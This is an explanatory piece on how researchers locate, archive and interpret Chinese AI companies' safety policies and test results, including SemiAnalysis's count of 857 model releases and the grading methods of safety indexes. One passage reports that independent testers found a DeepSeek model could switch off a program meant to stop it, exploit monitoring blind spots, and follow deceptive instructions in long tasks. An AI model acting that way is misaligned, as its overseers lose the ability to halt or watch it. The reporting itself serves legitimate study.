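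The fourth kind of document is one that people announce or cite but never publish. A possible example is version 4.0 of the AI Model Law, a proposal by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In spring 2026 they published an article on its ten main changes, including risk monitoring for foundation models, but Concordia AI noted at the time that the full text was not yet out. It may have been published since. A firmer example, from MERICS, is China's five-year plan for science and innovation, which was due in 2022 and which the science ministry kept secret.

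Two of MERICS's methods could help find other missing documents. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so if numbers 5 and 7 are public, number 6 probably exists. They also cite the higher-level documents that authorise them, including some that the government has never released. Company policies seldom have serial numbers, but their citations can also reveal unpublished documents. DeepSeek's summary, for instance, refers to an internal framework that the company has not promised to publish in full.

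### Saving copies and following the trackers

People who study China have learned to save a source when they first read it. Probe International's *As China's internet disappears, we lose parts of our collective memory* (2024) reports that the journalist Ian Johnson cited Internet Archive copies of the Chinese online sources in his book *Sparks* because he expected the originals to vanish. MERICS also links to archived copies of most Chinese sources in its endnotes.

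The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves pages automatically and on request. Perma.cc, a service from Harvard's law library, copies a page when an author cites it and gives the copy a permanent link. Using both is sensible because archives can fail too. UCA News' *Alarm over China's disappearing online content* relayed reports of trouble at an archive of 2.5 billion Chinese web pages run by researchers at Peking University.

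An archive outside China may run into the same blocks as a foreign reader, so an archived page may contain only an error message. It is worth opening the copy before relying on it. Brussee used Wayback copies to work out when websites had begun to refuse foreign visitors. The Anhui provincial government's website, for example, has done so consistently since October 2022.

A screenshot is a useful backup if it shows the full address and the date, but it is easy to crop or alter. For a PDF, the file itself is better evidence. Software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If two people saved DeepSeek's PDF independently and their hashes match, they have the same file. A match doesn't prove that the file came from DeepSeek, but it makes it much less likely that either person altered it later.

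每日经济新闻 notes that DeepSeek's summary is dated only "December 2026", and the exact day comes from press reports. A full record would give the date on the document, the day someone first saw it online, the day the researcher saved it and, if known, the day it disappeared.

Trackers help readers learn that a document exists in the first place. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, published four regular briefs between 10 September and 29 October 2026, covering new frameworks, company measures and expert proposals. Concordia AI's annual report, *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, came out on 14 July with an interactive website. The report is a good starting point for older material, but it predates TC260's Framework 3.0 and DeepSeek's policy summary. ChinAI, which Ding describes as "(sometimes) weekly", covers a broader range of Chinese writing on AI and translates some of it.

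Both trackers are selective, so a document missing from them may still exist. Concordia AI co-wrote the Shanghai framework and tested a model for DeepSeek, so it has a stake in some of the work it reports on. That is a reason to read its assessments with some care, but it hardly affects the newsletter's value as an index. If an issue gives a document's Chinese title, the document, or at least its announcement, existed by the date of that issue. The title and date can help a researcher find a copy after the original is gone.

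## What it means when no document is found

A search for a Chinese developer's safety policy or test results can find nothing for four reasons. The company may never have done the work, or may have done it and kept it private. It may have published the documents where the searcher did not look, or published them and later taken them down, as DeepSeek reportedly did with its policy summary. Writers often confuse these possibilities, usually by reporting that the company never did the work when they know only that nobody found a document.

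*Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian computer security site SecurityLab, claims in its full headline that China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. The text, however, is about a count of published safety tests, and it warns that a missing result does not mean the developer ran no tests of its own.

### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | What would support it | What is not enough |
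|---|---|---|
| The company did not do the work | An admission, an inspection or court record, or several staff accounts that agree | A search that finds nothing |
| It did the work but did not publish it | A filing with a regulator, a contract with an outside tester, or a later paper with dated tests | A general statement that the company takes safety seriously |
| It published the document and the searcher missed it | The document, with proof that it was public on the day of the search | A document that the company first posted later |
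| It published the document and then removed it | A saved copy, together with a page that has changed or gone | A broken link |

The first claim, that a company did no safety testing, is the hardest to establish, and it means little unless it specifies the test, the model and the date. A company may have checked a chatbot thousands of times for forbidden political content but never tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen. That company would have done safety testing, but no biological testing before release.

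The more likely a search is to find a published document, the more strongly a failed search suggests that there isn't one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a company has published a policy, and that a thorough search in Chinese and English, including on WeChat, would find an existing policy nine times out of ten. If that search finds nothing, the chance that a policy exists drops from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If an English-only search would find an existing policy four times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 38 per cent. These success rates are invented, but the difference between the two results is the reason to record where and in which languages someone searched.

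Neither search reveals much about private work, since both would find nothing whether a company had an unpublished policy or no policy.

### Tests that companies keep private

There is good evidence that Chinese companies do one kind of testing without publishing it. Filing a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration involves testing it against TC260's list of risks, so a company with a registered service has almost certainly done some testing, even if its website has no results.

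The filing is much weaker evidence about any particular model. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi each have a single entry in the official registry, although their developers have released many more models. The tests also deal mostly with content, so a filing is little evidence that a company has looked at cyberattacks or loss of control.

Some public test results cannot be matched to a specific model. CAICT's July 2025 tests covered 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. According to ChinAI, CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk, which leaves two that it presumably rated higher. If so, at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium risk or worse, because only four of the 15 models did better. But most of the results are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell which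 ones. A researcher looking for the result of a particular Qwen model would have to record "none found", even though CAICT may have tested it.

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. This is the best-known report of unpublished work on such risks.

This is plausible because DeepSeek promised in December 2024 to test its models before release, and its safety report on R1 shows that it examined the safety of at least one of them. A developer can also have good reasons to withhold results. A detailed report on which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, particularly if anyone can download the model.

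Sceptics reply that outsiders cannot check an unpublished test. "Evaluated" could mean an afternoon of trying prompts or several months of work with biologists. Without a publication, readers don't know which model DeepSeek tested, whether its filters were on, or what result would have stopped a release. People who speak anonymously about a company may also want it to look responsible. And if readers gave unpublished tests the same credit as published ones, any company could get that credit just by claiming to have run a test.

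The sceptics are right that a comparison of developers' published safety work should not enter "yes" for DeepSeek based on the newspaper's report. But their objection doesn't show that the tests didn't happen, so "none" would also be wrong. An accurate entry would be "Reported by unnamed sources, results unpublished".

A developer can withhold dangerous details, such as the prompts that worked, and still publish its method and a summary. It can also let outsiders test the model. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But the model could still switch off a program designed to stop it and exploit blind spots in the monitoring. In long tasks, it could also obey deceptive instructions. These findings are evidence about the model, but they don't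 establish what DeepSeek knew when it released it.

### SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, quantified the missing safety test results. China Economic Review (2026) gives the main figures in a summary of a Reuters story, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

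SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases and some kind of disclosure for 44. For 31 of the 44, it could match a published safety result to a specific model, and nine of these had the result at or before launch. The other 13 had a disclosure but no matched result.

SecurityLab adds that 16 models received results only after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. At first sight these could be 16 further models on top of the 31. They can't all be, since that would make 47 releases with a disclosure and there are only 44. The natural reading is that they belong to the 31, which produces this breakdown:

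| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Matched result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Matched result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some disclosure, but no matched result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The figures six and 13 come from subtraction, and the press accounts explain neither. SemiAnalysis may have been unable to date the six results. The 13 could be model cards that mention safety without giving a result, or results for a family of models that the firm could not tie to one version.

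SecurityLab describes the 813 releases as having no public test results, while China Economic Review says they had "no safety disclosure". Only the second description fits the counts, because 826 releases lacked a matched result.

The count included only results on specific subjects, which SecurityLab lists as harmful answers, attempts to get round restrictions, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek published its policy summary two months after the count, but publishing it earlier would not have changed the 3.6 per cent, because a general safety policy would not have qualified.

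A qualifying result also doesn't have to concern the risks in a frontier safety framework. Of the nine results available at launch, four covered behavioural safety, which is roughly how a model responds to its users. Only three documents included tests of cyber or biological capabilities, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of that kind. The count of three is therefore more relevant than the figure of 31 to someone looking for Chinese counterparts to American capability tests.

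Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. SecurityLab calls them the most noticeable gap because 93 per cent of their releases had no published results, though that is slightly lower than the share for all releases. The gap is worrying because these models are among the most capable, but their developers were no more secretive about them than about other models.

### What the count leaves open

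Neither SecurityLab nor China Economic Review reports whether SemiAnalysis searched Chinese-language pages or WeChat. If its researchers searched in Chinese and checked the companies' WeChat public accounts, most of the 813 releases probably have no published result. If they relied on English model cards and technical reports, some of the 813 may belong under "published and missed".

The two articles don't define a "release" either. The total averages about 95 per company in less than six years, so SemiAnalysis must have counted many variants separately. Suppose a company publishes a model in five sizes, each as a base version and a chat version, and gives safety results only for the largest chat version. Only one in ten of its releases would have a safety result, which could make the company look secretive, although it would be equally correct to say that every model family has one.

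There is good reason to count each version separately, because a smaller or later version can behave differently from the one the company tested, and many people may download it. But the result can mislead readers who take a share of releases for a share of companies or of important models. A company that publishes dozens of small variants also counts for far more in the total than one that publishes a few large models.

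The count gives a model from 2021 the same weight as one from 2026, although developers had hardly begun to publish frontier safety frameworks before 2023. A low total could therefore hide a recent improvement, which only yearly figures would show. The articles also give no matching figure for American developers. The count is good evidence that published results are scarce among these nine companies, but it doesn't show which country's developers publish more.

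Results can also be published after a count closes. AsiaOne published its story about the DeepSeek tests on 28 October 2026, nearly three weeks after Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's figures. The median delay among the late results was 42 days, so some models from August and September may have gained a result since the count. A researcher who repeats the count should note when each document appeared, so that new documents aren't mistaken for ones the first count missed.

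### How much one missed document changes

Suppose a researcher checks the same nine companies for a published safety policy and finds two. A colleague who reads Chinese then finds a third, which was on a company's website all along under a title with no obvious English equivalent. The share of companies found to have a policy rises from 22 to 33 per cent.

The same mistake has a much smaller effect on a count of releases, unless the document covers many models at once.

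| What the searcher missed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy, among nine companies | 2 of 9 (22%) | 3 of 9 (33%) | 11 points |
| A result for one model, among 857 releases | 31 (3.6%) | 32 (3.7%) | 0.1 points |
| A report with results for 12 models, among 857 releases | 31 (3.6%) | 43 (5.0%) | 1.4 points |

With only nine companies, listing them by name is better than giving a percentage. Readers can see from "two of nine, after a search in English" how easily the figure could change, and if the companies are named, someone who knows of a third policy can point it out.

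SemiAnalysis's main finding is harder to overturn. Its researchers would have to have missed results for 55 models for the share of releases with a matched result to rise to 10 per cent, and for almost 400 models for it to reach half. They could plausibly have missed 55 through an incomplete search in Chinese, if a few long reports each covered a whole family of models, but they are very unlikely to have missed almost 400 that way.

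Someone could check this without repeating the whole search by picking 50 of the 813 releases at random and looking for each one thoroughly in Chinese, including on WeChat. If they found nothing, the share of the 813 with a missed result would probably be below 6 per cent (about 49 releases), because at that rate a random sample of 50 would contain no missed results less than one time in twenty. The overall share could then be as high as 9 per cent, but not much higher. If they did find any, where they found them would also show which channel the original search had missed.

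### How two indexes gather their evidence

Published indexes have the same problem, because a developer can get a low mark for bad practice or because the researchers never saw the relevant document. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, bases its grades on public documents and a survey it sends to the companies. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses, item by item, what developers disclose about their large general-purpose models.

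A company can use the survey to describe internal tests that it has never published and that no search would find. Tests that seemed "not done" then count as "done and not published". The answer is still the company's own account, so the sceptics' objection to DeepSeek's reported tests applies here too. If a company doesn't answer, the graders have only the public documents, and a gap in their Chinese search matters more. Failing to reply is also different from answering "no", because a company may ignore a foreign questionnaire for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of staff who handle English correspondence.

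Each edition also has a cutoff date for evidence. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers evidence up to 8 November 2025 and warns that several American models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, came out too late to be included. A Chinese policy from the same few weeks would be missing for the same reason.

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) describes the ranking as semiannual, so it can take months for a new document to affect a grade. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. That edition came out in July, before DeepSeek's December policy, so citing its grades as evidence that DeepSeek has no policy would now be wrong.

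A grade for a Chinese company is easier to interpret if the reader knows which edition it comes from, the closing date for evidence, whether the company answered the survey, and which languages the researchers searched in. Without the last two, the reader can't tell how much a low grade reflects the company's silence rather than gaps in the search.

The Stanford index makes individual entries easier to check. In its report on DeepSeek, Stanford CRFM puts text from the company's documents beside links to the sources and an assessor's comment. The entry on the sources of DeepSeek's training data quotes the company's acknowledgement that some web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek adds that it did not deliberately include such material in the final phase of pre-training (the first and largest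 stage of training).

The assessor found that these documents explain how DeepSeek acquired data for its V3 model, but do not distinguish pages that DeepSeek collected itself from existing public datasets. The researchers had found the documents, and only part of the answer was missing. A yes-or-no column in a table would not show the difference between a missing document and an incomplete answer.

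Both links in the entry lead to English texts: the *Nature* supplement and the English version of DeepSeek's explanation of its training. The entry therefore depends on an English page whose Chinese counterpart may contain more. Stanford's researchers may have checked Chinese sources too but preferred to cite pages their readers could understand.

A developer can correct this kind of gap by replying with the missing document. For the first edition of the Stanford index, in 2023, researchers let ten developers, none of them Chinese, contest their draft scores, and changed some scores as a result. If a developer doesn't reply, an outside reader can still send the document, and the quotations and links show which entry it would change.
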